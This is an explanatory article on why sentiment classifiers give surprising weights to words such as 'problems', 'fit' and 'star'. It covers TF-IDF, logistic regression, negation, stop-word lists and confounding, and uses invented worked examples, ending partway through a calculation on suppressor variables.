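# Counterintuitive word–label associations in sentiment classifiers: causes, detection and explanation

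## Word weights in sentiment classifiers, and when they look wrong

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text as positive or negative about something, such as a film or a product. The simpler kinds use many labelled texts to learn a number, called a weight, for each word. A weight above zero pushes the prediction towards "positive", and a weight below zero pushes it towards "negative". Most readers could guess the sign for "great" or "terrible", but other weights look like mistakes. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers on Amazon product reviews and found that the word "problems" predicts a positive review, while "fit", in reviews of car products, predicts a negative one.

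On their account, neither weight is an error, because satisfied buyers write that they had no problems, and people who buy car parts tend to mention fit when the part did not fit. But such weights can confuse people who are trying to understand the classifier. Explanations of a model often list the features that influence it most, and a user who sees "problems" on the positive side of such a list has some reason to suspect a fault. To judge whether there is one, the user needs to know something about what a weight is and how a classifier uses it.

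### From a review to numbers

A feature is a property of the text that the classifier takes as input. In the classifiers of Qu and colleagues, every feature is a unigram, a single word considered without the words around it. The program splits a review into words, counts them, and stores the counts in a list with one place for each word in the vocabulary. This representation is called a bag of words. Nearly all the counts are zero because each review uses only a small part of the vocabulary. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, the guide to a Python library that Qu and colleagues cite for this step, estimates that 10,000 short emails contain about 100,000 different words, of which each email uses between 100 and 1,000.

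A bag of words does not record word order. In the guide's example, "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" become the same list of numbers. For sentiment, this loss matters most with negation, because a bag that contains "no" and "problems" does not show whether "no" came before "problems".

Many programs first delete stop words, very common words such as "the" and "and" that supposedly carry little information, and "no" is often among them. The English stop list of Snowball, a software project for processing words, includes "no", "nor" and "not" along with forms like "wouldn't", so "no problems" becomes "problems". Stop lists are widely used but not always carefully made. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, point to lists that include "hasn't" but not "hadn't", and to the surprising inclusion of "computer". Qu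 and colleagues removed stop words but do not print their list, so it is unclear whether their data kept "no". Even if it did, "problems" would still be a separate feature with the same weight in "no problems" as in "nothing but problems".

The counts then go through a reweighting step, TF-IDF, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". It scales down words that turn up everywhere and so distinguish little. In the default version of scikit-learn, the value of a word t in a review d is

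tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t), with idf(t) = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the review, n is the number of reviews in the collection, and df is the number of reviews that contain the word. The idf is 1 for a word found in every review and about 4 for a word found in one review out of twenty. Finally, the program divides each of a review's values by the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives every review vector the same length, so a long review does not outweigh a short one merely by containing more words.

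### From numbers to a probability

Logistic regression, the type of classifier in this case, multiplies each feature value by the weight of that feature, adds up the products, and adds one further constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sum z can be any positive or negative number. Logistic regression treats it as the log-odds of the positive label, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that the review is positive. The program then computes p with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.50, log-odds of 1 to 0.73, of 2 to 0.88 and of 3 to 0.95. The program labels the review positive if p is above 0.50.

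If the stop list removes "no" from the review "Great fit, no problems", three features remain. This example uses a collection of 200,000 reviews and a bias of zero, and the review counts and weights below are made-up round numbers.

| Word | Reviews containing it | idf | TF-IDF value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 40,000 | 2.61 | 0.45 | +6.0 | +2.70 |
| fit | 20,000 | 3.30 | 0.57 | −3.0 | −1.71 |
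| problems | 10,000 | 4.00 | 0.69 | +2.0 | +1.38 |

Each word occurs once, so its raw value equals its idf. The square root of 2.61² + 3.30² + 4.00² is about 5.80, and dividing each raw value by this gives the fourth column. The products add up to 2.37, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.91. The program correctly classifies the review as positive, even though "fit" has a negative weight.

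Without its stop words, the complaint "Problems with the fit" is reduced to "problems" and "fit", with values of 0.77 and 0.64. "Problems" contributes 1.54 to the sum and "fit" contributes −1.92, which gives −0.38 and a 0.41 probability of a positive review. The label is again right, but only narrowly, and this time "problems" pushed the sum in the wrong direction. A word's weight can improve predictions for most reviews that contain the word and still make them worse for some.

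The sign of a weight shows which label the feature favors, and its size shows how strongly, in units of log-odds. If a feature's value rises by one while the others stay the same, the log-odds change by the weight. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so the 1.38 that "problems" contributed to the first review multiplied the odds of a positive label by about four. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, recommend putting features on comparable scales before comparing the sizes of their weights. TF-IDF does this only in part, because it gives rarer words larger values. In the table, "great" has three times the weight of "problems" but contributes only about twice as much.

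A word's weight describes its effect on the classifier's score when all other features are held fixed. Training sets all the weights together, so each weight reflects what a word adds to the prediction given the other words in the vocabulary, which can differ from what the word would predict by itself.

### The Amazon classifiers

Jurafsky and Martin write that one would expect a high positive weight for "awesome" and a very negative one for "abysmal". Qu and colleagues looked for words that break this expectation. They used reviews from five product categories in a large public collection: Automotive, Electronics, Pet Supplies, Home and Kitchen, and Sports and Outdoors. They counted one-star reviews as negative and five-star reviews as positive, and left out everything in between, which makes the labels cleaner and the task easier. The weights therefore reflect the contrast between very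 unhappy and very happy customers and may not carry over to lukewarm reviews.

For each category, they trained a separate logistic regression classifier on 200,000 reviews, half of them positive, with TF-IDF values of unigrams as features. They tested each classifier on 10,000 other reviews from the same category, also half positive. All five reached an F1 score of at least 0.90, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reviews labelled positive that are positive, and recall, the share of positive reviews that the classifier finds. For example, a classifier that finds 4,500 of the 5,000 positive reviews and wrongly labels 500 negative ones as positive scores 0.90.

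The researchers took the 200 words with the highest weights in each classifier as predictive of positive sentiment and the 200 with the lowest as predictive of negative sentiment. A word therefore counts as predictive because of its rank, and the cut-off at 200 is a convention. Each product category has its own ranking, so the same word can predict opposite sentiments in different categories. For example, "minutes" predicts a positive review for car products and a negative one for pet products.

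### What makes a feature unintuitive

Qu and colleagues call a word an "unintuitive feature" if the classifier relies on it to predict the label, its link to the label holds on new data, and people do not expect that link. "Terrible" with a negative weight meets the first two conditions but not the third.

The second condition separates an unintuitive feature from a product of overfitting. A classifier overfits when its weights reproduce accidents of the training data. Suppose that the name of a small town occurs in only four training reviews, all with five stars. The name then separates the labels perfectly in the training data, and training tends to give it a large positive weight. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a feature that occurs in only one class by chance gets a very high weight unless the training procedure penalises large weights. Such a weight would puzzle a user as much as the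 one on "problems", but the user should distrust it, since the next reviews that mention the town may be positive or negative. The weight on "problems" still fits new reviews, even though the user doesn't know the reason for it.

Qu and colleagues argue that the Amazon words are valid features rather than products of overfitting, because the classifiers do well on the task. With 200,000 training reviews per category, the argument is plausible, but an F1 score measures a classifier's overall performance and could stay above 0.90 even if a few of the top 400 weights were accidental. The researchers applied a stricter filter to the words they later asked people to explain. They kept a word only if a classifier trained without it did significantly worse, which is evidence about that particular word.

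The third condition depends on what people expect, which varies from person to person. A mechanic who has sent back many wrong parts might well expect "fit" to signal a complaint. Qu and colleagues estimated the average reader's expectation using a language model that gives the probability that a word, seen alone, conveys positive sentiment. They used that probability to sort surprising words into two kinds.

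A word is paradoxical if its weight is opposite to its expected sentiment. "Problems", for example, sounds negative but has a positive weight, and "fit" is the reverse. To count a word as paradoxical, the researchers required an estimated probability below 0.2 if it was among the 200 most positive words, or above 0.8 if it was among the 200 most negative.

Words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 suggest no clear sentiment, and Qu and colleagues counted them as unintuitive whether their weight was positive or negative. Two examples from their study, "zipper" and "seal", name parts of a product, so a reader has little reason to expect either to be positive or negative. A weight on such a word seems unexplained but contradicts nothing the reader believed. A paradoxical weight, such as the one on "problems", looks backwards and can lead readers to conclude that the classifier is broken,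 so an explanation of it has to overcome a prior belief.

### A dangerous case from medicine

Surprising features also appear outside product reviews. Qu and colleagues mention unexpected regression weights in econometrics, psychology and education, and a hotel-review classifier for which the word "Chicago" was a strong sign that a review of a Chicago hotel was fake. The highest-stakes case comes from a large project in the mid-1990s, which tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the systems produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually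 sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on 9,847 patients from one of the old datasets, they found the same pattern.

Acting on the asthma pattern could have killed people, because a low predicted risk would have counted in favour of sending asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had made their risk low. Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because those patients would have had the same care. The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they worried that nobody could inspect the neural networks for similar patterns. In a logistic regression, a person can find the weight and set it to zero or reverse its sign. The project therefore gave up its neural networks, although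 they had clearly outperformed logistic regression on one dataset.

Whether such a weight needs repair depends on the use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls a pneumonia model with the asthma pattern good for health insurers but unfit for treatment decisions until someone edits it. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive, and with that care, patients with asthma really are at lower risk. Labelling product reviews is closer to the insurer's task. The classifier has to predict star ratings from the way customers already write, and a positive weight on "problems" helps it do that. A manufacturer who read the same weight as a finding about what customers like would be making the same mistake as a doctor who treated asthma patients as outpatients because the model rated them low-risk.

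## How reviewers' language reverses a word's usual sentiment

Several writing habits among reviewers link words to unexpected labels. One is negation, which puts a normally negative word like "problems" into five-star reviews when buyers write "no more problems". Buyers also mention some basic requirements mainly when a product fails to meet them, put neutral words into stock phrases of praise or complaint, and use the same word about different things in different product categories.

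### Prior and contextual polarity

Many sentiment programs start from a lexicon, a list of words marked as positive or negative. In *Recognizing Contextual Polarity*, Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann (2009) call the sentiment listed for a word its prior polarity, and the sentiment of the expression in which it appears its contextual polarity. In one of their examples, an environmentalist sees "no reason at all to believe" that polluters will become reasonable. "Reasonable" has a positive prior polarity, but here it is part of a negative judgement. A word can also lose its sentiment, as "trust" does in the name of an organisation.

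To find out how often the two differ, Wilson and colleagues used English-language news articles from the world press. Annotators read each sentence in full and marked the opinions in it as positive, negative, both or neutral. Two annotators who labelled the same 447 expressions agreed on 82% of them. The researchers then took 3,761 occurrences of words from a lexicon of more than 8,000 and tested a simple rule that assumes every word keeps its prior polarity. The rule was right 48% of the time, while labelling every occurrence neutral would have been right 61% of the time.

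| Prior polarity | Neutral in context | Positive in context | Negative in context | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 784 | 371 | 181 | 11 | 1,347 |
| Negative | 698 | 40 | 622 | 13 | 1,373 |
| Neutral | 798 | 81 | 149 | 4 | 1,032 |

(The table leaves out nine occurrences of words that the lexicon lists as both positive and negative.)

About 76% of the errors came from words that have a prior polarity but expressed no sentiment in context. Only 11% were outright reversals. Positive words appeared in negative phrases 181 times, while negative words appeared in positive phrases 40 times. In the news, at least, positive words in complaints (like "fit") are much more common than negative words in praise (like "problems").

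Kessler and Schütze (2012), in *Classification of Inconsistent Sentiment Words Using Syntactic Constructions*, compared the polarity of 2,930 sentiment words in customer reviews of products with the polarity of the sentences around them. The two disagreed for 824 words, or 28%. In a preliminary check, however, about half of the mismatched words expressed no sentiment, such as "slow" in a sentence that praised a camera for being easy to hold steady at slower shutter speeds. That would put true reversals at roughly one sentiment word in seven.

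The "slow" example matters for the Amazon classifiers because they predict the label of a whole review. A word helps with that if it appears more often in one kind of review than in the other, which can happen as easily with a neutral word as with one whose usual sentiment is reversed.

Prior polarity is less certain than a lexicon makes it look. Wilson and colleagues changed about 80 of the entries they took from older lists, and one list had "apocalypse" as a positive word. In his lecture slides *Sentiment analysis*, Potts (2014) compared their lexicon with four others. It disagreed with three of them on 3% or less of the words they shared, but with the fourth, SentiWordNet, on 27%. Part of that gap may arise because SentiWordNet scores each sense of a word separately, so Potts had to choose one sense per word before comparing them. People who judge words out of context may also lean towards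 the most positive reading, as a reviewer suggested to Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*. This could be part of the reason "fit" is considered positive.

### Word lists chosen by people

Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, tested how well people can choose words that distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. One graduate student in computer science proposed ten words, including "dazzling" and "unwatchable", and another proposed seventeen, including "gripping" and "boring". For each list, a program counted the positive and negative words in each of 700 positive and 700 negative reviews and chose the side with more matches. It was right for 58% of the reviews with the first list and 64% with the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

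Pang and colleagues made a third list of fourteen items after looking at word counts in the reviews, and it reached 69% accuracy. Most of the entries are unsurprising ("wonderful", "worst"), but "still" is listed as positive, and the question mark and exclamation mark are listed as negative. The researchers doubt that anyone would have thought of "still" or "?" by introspection. Both make sense in hindsight, because the question mark often appears in sentences like "What was the director thinking?" and "still" in sentences like "Still, though, it was worth seeing". They don't explain the exclamation mark.

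The comparison somewhat favors the third list, because the counts behind it included the reviews used for the test. It is also better evidence of how well the students judged which words are common than of how well they judged which sentiment a word signals. With the first student's list, 75% of the reviews ended in a tie, mostly because they contained none of the ten words. The third list produced ties in only 16%. "Dazzling" is a good sign of a positive review, but it doesn't help classify a review that doesn't contain it. A classifier trained on thousands of words can use common ones that nobody would think to list, and the best of those that Pang and colleagues trained on single words reached 82.9% accuracy.

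Questions are one of several ways in which reviewers complain indirectly. "How could anyone sit through this movie?", another example from Pang and colleagues, is plainly negative, although none of its words are. *On Being Negative* (2017), a study of newspaper comments and online reviews, treats rhetorical figures as one of the ways writers express a negative judgement. A classifier that counts words can use only the ordinary words in such a complaint and perhaps a punctuation mark.

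### Negation

The clearest case in the Amazon reviews is "problems". In examples that Qu and colleagues extracted from their training data, positive reviews contain "no more problems" and "without any problems", while negative reviews contain "problems with" and "problems since". The examples don't show how many buyers use these phrases.

Kessler and Schütze call a grammatical pattern that reverses a word's sentiment a polarity-reversing construction. They define these constructions using a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which. In "I have had absolutely no problems with battery life", the construction is the direct link the parser finds between "no" and "problems", and it applies to any noun in the same position. Other constructions contain no negation word, as in "lack of quality" or a button that is "easy to hit accidentally".

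Their experiments indicate roughly how much of the reversal comes from plain negation. A program that only counted positive and negative words classified 76.1% of the review sentences correctly. When it also flipped the sentiment of words near one of nine negation words, such as "not" and "never", accuracy rose to 79.0%. A program that learned from the grammatical links around each word reached 80.9%. Lists of negation words therefore help but miss some cases, and the other constructions that reverse sentiment are hard to collect automatically. Of the 70 constructions that Kessler and Schütze's better extraction method ranked highest, only 20 actually reversed sentiment.

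People also tend to use negation words in negative contexts. In *On the negativity of negation*, Potts (2015) used large collections of informal texts to argue that negation is "persistently negative in the pragmatic sense". The claim is about when people use negation, since "not" itself only reverses a statement's meaning. Aithal and Tan found the same tendency in ten sets of English reviews, ranging from restaurant and hotel reviews to expert reviews of scientific papers. Negative reviews had more negations per sentence than positive ones in every set, and almost twice as many in the restaurant, hotel and scientific reviews. Three of the sets, which cover car products, pet supplies and sports goods on Amazon, come from the same public collection that Qu and colleagues used.

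Negation in negative reviews falls mostly on positive words. Aithal and Tan counted negations directly followed by a positive or a negative word, and in every set of reviews the most common combination was a negated positive word in a negative review. Unhappy restaurant guests often negate "recommend" and "clean", and even in negative film reviews, "fit" is among the twenty positive words that most often follow a negation. This pattern pulls positive words towards the negative label. "No problems" is an example of the less common case, in which negating a negative word expresses approval. "No" can therefore be more frequent in complaints while "problems" is more frequent in praise, which is consistent with a positive weight on "problems". When both words occur together, how a classifier divides the credit between them depends on training.

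On average, only 11.3% of the positive words in negative reviews come right after a negation. Yet when Aithal and Tan ran a neural sentiment classifier on the sentences of negative reviews, it labelled 65.1% of those containing a positive word as negative. This figure is approximate because the classifier was trained on whole reviews rather than sentences, but it suggests that writers often reverse a positive word's sentiment less directly, with phrases such as "fail to support" or "nor is the food great".

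Some of the other positive words describe hopes. In a restaurant review that Aithal and Tan reproduce, the guest was excited to try the place but was disappointed. Pang and colleagues found this pattern so often in film reviews that they named it "thwarted expectations". One reviewer writes that a film should be brilliant, praises the plot and the cast, and then concludes that it "can't hold up". Another spends most of the review calling a film about the Spice Girls awful, then admits to having loved it. Nearly all the sentiment words in these reviews point to the wrong label, and most of them have no negation nearby.

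Pang and colleagues also tagged every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that their classifiers treated "good" in "not very good" as a different feature from "good" in "a good film". Removing the tags made the results only slightly worse. At least in film reviews, classifiers seem to learn most of what they can from single words even if they ignore negation.

### Requirements that buyers mention when they fail

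"Fit" often occurs with a negation, but Qu and colleagues attribute its negative weight to what buyers choose to write about. Buyers expect a car part to fit, so they see no reason to mention it when it does. This explanation is pragmatic, since it concerns why people say things rather than what the words mean.

The word "fit" can appear mostly in complaints even when most parts fit. Suppose 1,000 people buy a part and it fits for 900 of them. If 20 of those 900 mention the fit in a review, and 50 of the other 100 do, then 50 of the 70 reviews with the word "fit" are complaints. Qu and colleagues trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, which would tilt the balance further. If buyers are happy exactly when the part fits, and mention the fit at the same rates, about 96% of the reviews with "fit" in such a balanced set would be negative.

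Some participants in their user study reasoned the same way. One wrote that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works". Another thought that buyers were more likely to complain about something as small as a seal than to praise it. A third pointed to the tense of "lasted", which implies that the product has stopped working. "Zipper" probably fits this pattern too, because few people praise a zipper for closing. But Qu and colleagues quote only one remark about it, that the word is more common in negative reviews, and they did not accept that as an explanation.

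The account is plausible, and it resembles Potts's explanation of negation, which rests on how negative sentences bear on the questions that speakers are trying to settle. "It doesn't fit" is worth writing because everyone assumed it would. But the evidence for the account consists of the researchers' reading of the reviews and of remarks like these. A direct test would compare reviews of products that differ in how much buyers take the requirement for granted. People who order shoes online can't count on a good fit, so if the account is right, happy customers should mention fit more often in those reviews than in reviews of car parts.

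### Fixed expressions

"Star" and "money" have negative weights in the Amazon classifiers, although the language model that Qu and colleagues used to estimate people's expectations rated both as positive. Much of the sentiment comes from the words around them. Negative reviews contain "one star", "half star" and "negative star", while positive reviews contain "5 star" and "star product". Similarly, "waste of money" and "want my money back" appear in negative reviews, and "worth the money" and "good value for money" in positive ones.

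Both words occur in praise and in complaint, so their negative weights need another explanation. A participant in the user study suggested one for "star". English uses the singular after "one" and the plural after "five", so a one-star reviewer who mentions the rating writes "star", while a five-star reviewer usually writes "stars". A classifier that treats the two forms as separate features can learn to associate "star" with negative reviews. Readers are unlikely to guess this, because "star" on its own suggests excellence.

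"One star" also differs from the other phrases in that it repeats the label, since the negative reviews in the Amazon data are the one-star ones. Pang and colleagues avoided this in their film reviews by removing the rating indicators before training. Unlike "one star", "waste of money" is an opinion about the product that people would understand in a review with no rating.

### Words that depend on the product

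The word "minutes" has a positive weight for car products and a negative weight for pet products because reviewers use it to describe different things. Buyers of car products write about quick installation, as in "5 minutes to install" and "installs in minutes". Buyers of pet products write about how soon the product broke, and typical phrases are "broke within minutes" and "didn't last 5 minutes". The word itself has the same meaning in both categories and is neutral in each.

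In other cases the word's meaning changes too. Wilson and colleagues give the example of "cool", which is a compliment to a car but a criticism of someone's manner. They also note that "fever" can express negative sentiment in some texts but is unlikely to in a medical one. For film reviews, Pang and colleagues contrast "I love this movie" with "This is a love story", where "love" only names a type of film. A participant in Qu and colleagues' study explained that "heavy" means sturdy, which makes sense for some products, but "heavy" is unlikely to be praise for running shoes.

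Such words are difficult for any general lexicon, which has to list one polarity for "cool" and none for "minutes". A classifier trained on one product category can do better within that category, but its weights may be wrong in another. For example, the weight of "minutes" learned from reviews of car products would be wrong for reviews of dog toys.

### Which habits should last

The evidence is broadest for negation. Aithal and Tan found it linked with negative texts in all ten of their review sets, which come from several sites and cover very different subjects. All ten sets are in English, however, and Aithal and Tan leave other languages to later work. "No problems" and "waste of money" are also everyday English, so a change of website or product should not affect them much.

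The weight on "star" is less likely to hold in other reviews because it depends on how a site collects its ratings. An unhappy customer has no reason to write "one star" on a site with marks out of ten, and in film reviews "star" may well refer to an actor. "Minutes" should keep its link to praise as long as car owners install parts themselves, but only in reviews of such parts.

Requirements like "fit" and "zipper" fall in between. Reviewers of any kind of product probably tend to complain about basic features that fail and ignore those that work, but the words they use depend on what goes wrong with the products on sale. If manufacturers switched to a better zipper, the complaints would stop and "zipper" would become a much weaker sign of a negative review. Because Qu and colleagues drew their test reviews from the same collection as the training data, their results cannot show how quickly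 such a weight goes out of date.

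## How training turns word counts into surprising weights

The word "problems" turns up in five-star reviews because of phrases like "no more problems". Classifiers trained on the same reviews can give the word a positive or a negative weight, depending on which other features they have. A small invented corpus can show this.

### One corpus, three classifiers

The corpus has 2,000 reviews, half of them positive. Some contain "problems", some contain a negator ("no", "not" or "without"), and some contain both.

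| Review contains | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 700 | 500 | 58% |
| a negator only | 200 | 460 | 30% |
| "problems" only | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| both | 90 | 10 | 90% |

"Problems" without a negator usually means a complaint, and so does a negator without "problems". The two together are nearly always praise.

Each of the three classifiers is a logistic regression. To keep the arithmetic simple, a feature has the value 1 if the review contains the word and 0 if it does not. Training looks for the weights that make the actual labels as probable as possible, which means that it maximises the sum, over all reviews, of

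y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and p is the predicted probability of a positive label. At the maximum, a small change in any weight makes no difference to the sum. This gives one condition for each feature x, again summed over all reviews:

Σ (y − p)x = 0

For features with values of 0 and 1, the condition means that the predicted probabilities for the reviews containing a word must add up to the number of those reviews that are positive. The bias imposes the same condition on the whole corpus.

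The one-word classifier has "problems" as its only feature. The word appears in 140 reviews, of which 100 are positive. Of the 1,860 reviews without it, 900 are positive. The weight is the difference in the log-odds of a positive review between the two groups, ln(100/40) − ln(900/960), or +0.98.

The two-word classifier also has a feature for negators. That feature gets a weight of −0.93, since negators occur mostly in complaints, and the weight on "problems" rises to +1.36. The negator lowers the scores of the 100 reviews that contain both words, but the predictions for all 140 reviews with "problems" must still add up to 100 positives, so the weight on "problems" has to be larger to offset the negator.

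The pair classifier has a third feature, which is 1 only if a review contains both words. Its weights are −1.44 on "problems", −1.17 on the negator and +4.47 on the pair. Because it has four parameters (a bias and three weights) for four groups of reviews, it can match the share of positive reviews in every group exactly.

| Classifier | Bias | "problems" | Negator | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-word | −0.06 | +0.98 | – | – |
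| two-word | +0.26 | +1.36 | −0.93 | – |
| pair | +0.34 | −1.44 | −1.17 | +4.47 |

The predicted probabilities of a positive label show what the simpler classifiers get wrong.

| Review contains | Actual share positive | One-word | Two-word | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 58% | 48% | 56% | 58% |
| a negator only | 30% | 48% | 34% | 30% |
| "problems" only | 25% | 71% | 83% | 25% |
| both | 90% | 71% | 67% | 90% |

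The two-word classifier gives reviews with "problems" and no negator an 83% chance of being positive, although only 25% of them are. It therefore predicts about 33 positives in this group, where there are 10. Among reviews with both words, it predicts about 67 where there are 90, so the two errors cancel out and the total of 100 is right. The classifier has only one weight for "problems" and must use it in both groups. Reviews with both words outnumber those with "problems" alone, so they largely determine the sign of that weight.

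These errors reduce overall accuracy only slightly. With the usual cut-off of 0.50, the one-word classifier labels 53% of the corpus correctly, the two-word classifier 63% and the pair classifier 64%. Adding the pair corrects only 20 labels out of 2,000, because "problems" without a negator is rare. Pang and colleagues also found that marking the words after a negation hardly improved their classifiers on real film reviews.

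### Marginal and conditional association

The marginal association between a word and a label is measured without regard to other words. In the corpus, "problems" has a positive marginal association because 71% of the reviews with it are positive, compared with 48% of the reviews without it. A conditional association is measured only among reviews that are alike in the other features. Among reviews without a negator, 25% of those with "problems" are positive, compared with 58% of those without it. Among reviews with a negator, the shares are 90% and 30%.

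In the one-word classifier, the weight of "problems" measures its marginal association with the label. In the two-word classifier, the weight is a compromise between two conditional associations with opposite signs. The pair classifier separates these associations, but a user who reads only its weight of −1.44 for "problems" will still misunderstand the word's effect, because −1.44 is the effect only in reviews without a negator. In a review with a negator, adding "problems" also activates the pair feature, so the log-odds rise by 4.47 − 1.44 = 3.03.

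Economists know this mistake well. Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, collected forty examples of regressions in which a weight had, or could have had, an unexpected sign. One predicts exam scores from students' grade averages and the product of grade average and class attendance. For most students, a higher grade average raises the predicted score even though its own weight is negative, because it also increases the product, which has a positive weight. Reading the negative weight alone would wrongly suggest that better students do worse in the exam.

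In another of Kennedy's examples, a model of house prices gives a negative weight to having a family room. The model also includes floor area, so the weight reflects a comparison between houses of the same size. In such a comparison, a family room takes space from other rooms, which buyers may value more. The regression is correct, but the negative weight surprises readers who mistake a conditional association for a marginal one. Users make the same mistake when they take a word's weight to be the overall sentiment of the reviews that contain it.

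Pair features would remove some of the surprises in review classifiers, but not all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million possible pairs, most of which hardly ever occur. Qu and colleagues also point out that explanations based on pairs settle only simple cases such as negation, since sentiment can depend on longer patterns. (Neural classifiers can learn combinations of words without a separate feature for each.)

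### What happens when the stop words go

The two-word and pair classifiers need the negators. If the program deletes negators as stop words, only the one-word classifier is left, and it cannot distinguish the reviews that are 25% positive from those that are 90% positive. The usual argument for removing stop words, that they carry little information, is therefore hard to make for negators.

Where they mention removing stop words, Qu and colleagues cite both scikit-learn and Bird, Klein and Loper's handbook for NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. The English list in scikit-learn's *stop_words.py*, from version 0.18 of the library, contains "no", "not" and "without", as well as "never" and "nothing". The tutorial *Stop words with NLTK* prints an older version of the NLTK list, which has "no" and "not" but lacks "without". The two lists have different effects on the phrases that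 Qu and colleagues found around "problems":

| Phrase in the reviews | Usual label | After scikit-learn's list | After NLTK's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| no more problems | positive | problems | problems |
| without any problems | positive | problems | without problems |
| problems with | negative | problems | problems |
| problems since | negative | problems | problems since |

Scikit-learn's stop-word list reduces all four phrases to the same word because it removes the words that signal praise ("no", "without") as well as those that signal complaint ("with", "since").

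Some negations survive stop-word removal because of how programs split words. As Nothman and colleagues explain, scikit-learn's default settings cut words at the apostrophe, so "doesn't" becomes "doesn", which is not on its stop list. The list also lacks "does". "Doesn't fit" therefore becomes "doesn fit", which keeps a trace of the negation, while "does not fit" becomes "does fit". NLTK's tools split "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", and the older list removes only "does".

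Stop-word lists also affect "star". scikit-learn's list includes "one" and "five", and its default settings drop single-character words such as "5". "One star" and "5 star" both become "star", while "five stars" becomes "stars". If the Amazon classifiers worked this way, whether the word was singular or plural was one of the few remaining clues to the rating in such phrases, which would support the participant's explanation of the negative weight on "star".

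Qu and colleagues do not name their stop-word list, so which of this applies to the Amazon classifiers can only be inferred. Both of the lists they might have taken from the cited software contain "no" and "not". If they used either, the "no" in "no problems" was removed, and the weight on "problems" was probably similar in kind to the one in the one-word classifier. It would average over praise and complaints, though remaining words like "didn" or "without" would help somewhat to separate the two. If they made their own list, it could have left the negators in the text.

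Removing stop words hides the cause of the surprising sign but does not create it. In the invented corpus, "problems" has a positive weight with or without the negator feature, and the weight is larger with it. After stop word removal, a user who looks through the features for a "no" to explain this weight will not find one. Removal may not bring much benefit either. According to Nothman and colleagues, the programmer who added scikit-learn's stop word list in 2010 left it off by default, on the grounds that it did not improve text classification.

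TF-IDF may strengthen the effect. If a review consists only of "No problems" and the program deletes "no", then "problems" is the only feature left and its value is 1. In a long complaint with fifty equally rare words, its value is about 0.14. Each word in a short review therefore has more influence on its weight. If satisfied buyers write shorter reviews than angry ones, "problems" gets a more positive weight than it would from the number of reviews alone.

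### Weights that contradict the label distribution

In the one-word and two-word classifiers, the positive weight on "problems" at least agrees with its label distribution, the shares of positive and negative reviews among those that contain it. A weight can also have the opposite sign, even if every feature is a single word. Suppose that buyers use "prompt" mostly in complaints that ended with a prompt refund:

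| Review contains | Positive | Negative | Odds of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 |
| "prompt" only | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| "refund" only | 20 | 160 | 0.125 |
| both | 40 | 160 | 0.25 |

Of the 340 reviews with "prompt", only 41% are positive. If "prompt" is the only feature, its weight is −0.42. But "prompt" doubles the odds of a positive review whether or not the review mentions a refund, so a classifier with both words gives "prompt" a weight of ln 2, or +0.69, and "refund" a weight of −2.30. "Prompt" has a negative weight on its own because it appears more often in reviews that mention a refund, which are much less likely to be positive. When "refund" is also a feature, its weight captures that difference.

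Kennedy describes the same reversal in a study of smoking. Researchers asked a sample of women whether they smoked and checked 20 years later who was still alive. The smokers were more likely to have survived, which could happen if most of them were young and most of the non-smokers were old. Adding age to the regression explained the result. Age corresponds to "refund" here, and a model that omits it attributes the effect of the smokers' youth to smoking.

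Both numbers about "prompt" are correct, but they measure different things. The label distribution shows what kind of review contains the word, while the weight shows how the word changes the score of a review whose other words are already known. Qu and colleagues used the sign of the weight as the correct answer when they asked people to judge a word's sentiment, and they showed some of those people the label distribution. They do not report how often the label distribution and the sign of the weight differed.

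### Words that predict nothing by themselves

A feature can have a large weight even when its label distribution is perfectly balanced. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss such features, which statisticians call suppressor variables. A suppressor improves predictions although it has no association with the label. In one of the paper's examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model can predict the disease from blood pressure more accurately if it also uses age. It then gives age a weight, although the disease is equally common among young and old.

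They also give a mathematical version. The label Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

X₁ = Z + H₁
X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. In one of their settings, the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation c is 0.8. X₂ does not contain Z, so it has the same distribution for both labels, and a classifier with only X₂ could do no better than guess. But X₂ carries information about the noise in X₁. With s₁ and s₂ as the standard deviations of the noise, the best estimate of H₁ from X₂ is

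c(s₁/s₂)X₂ = 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × X₂ ≈ 1.01X₂

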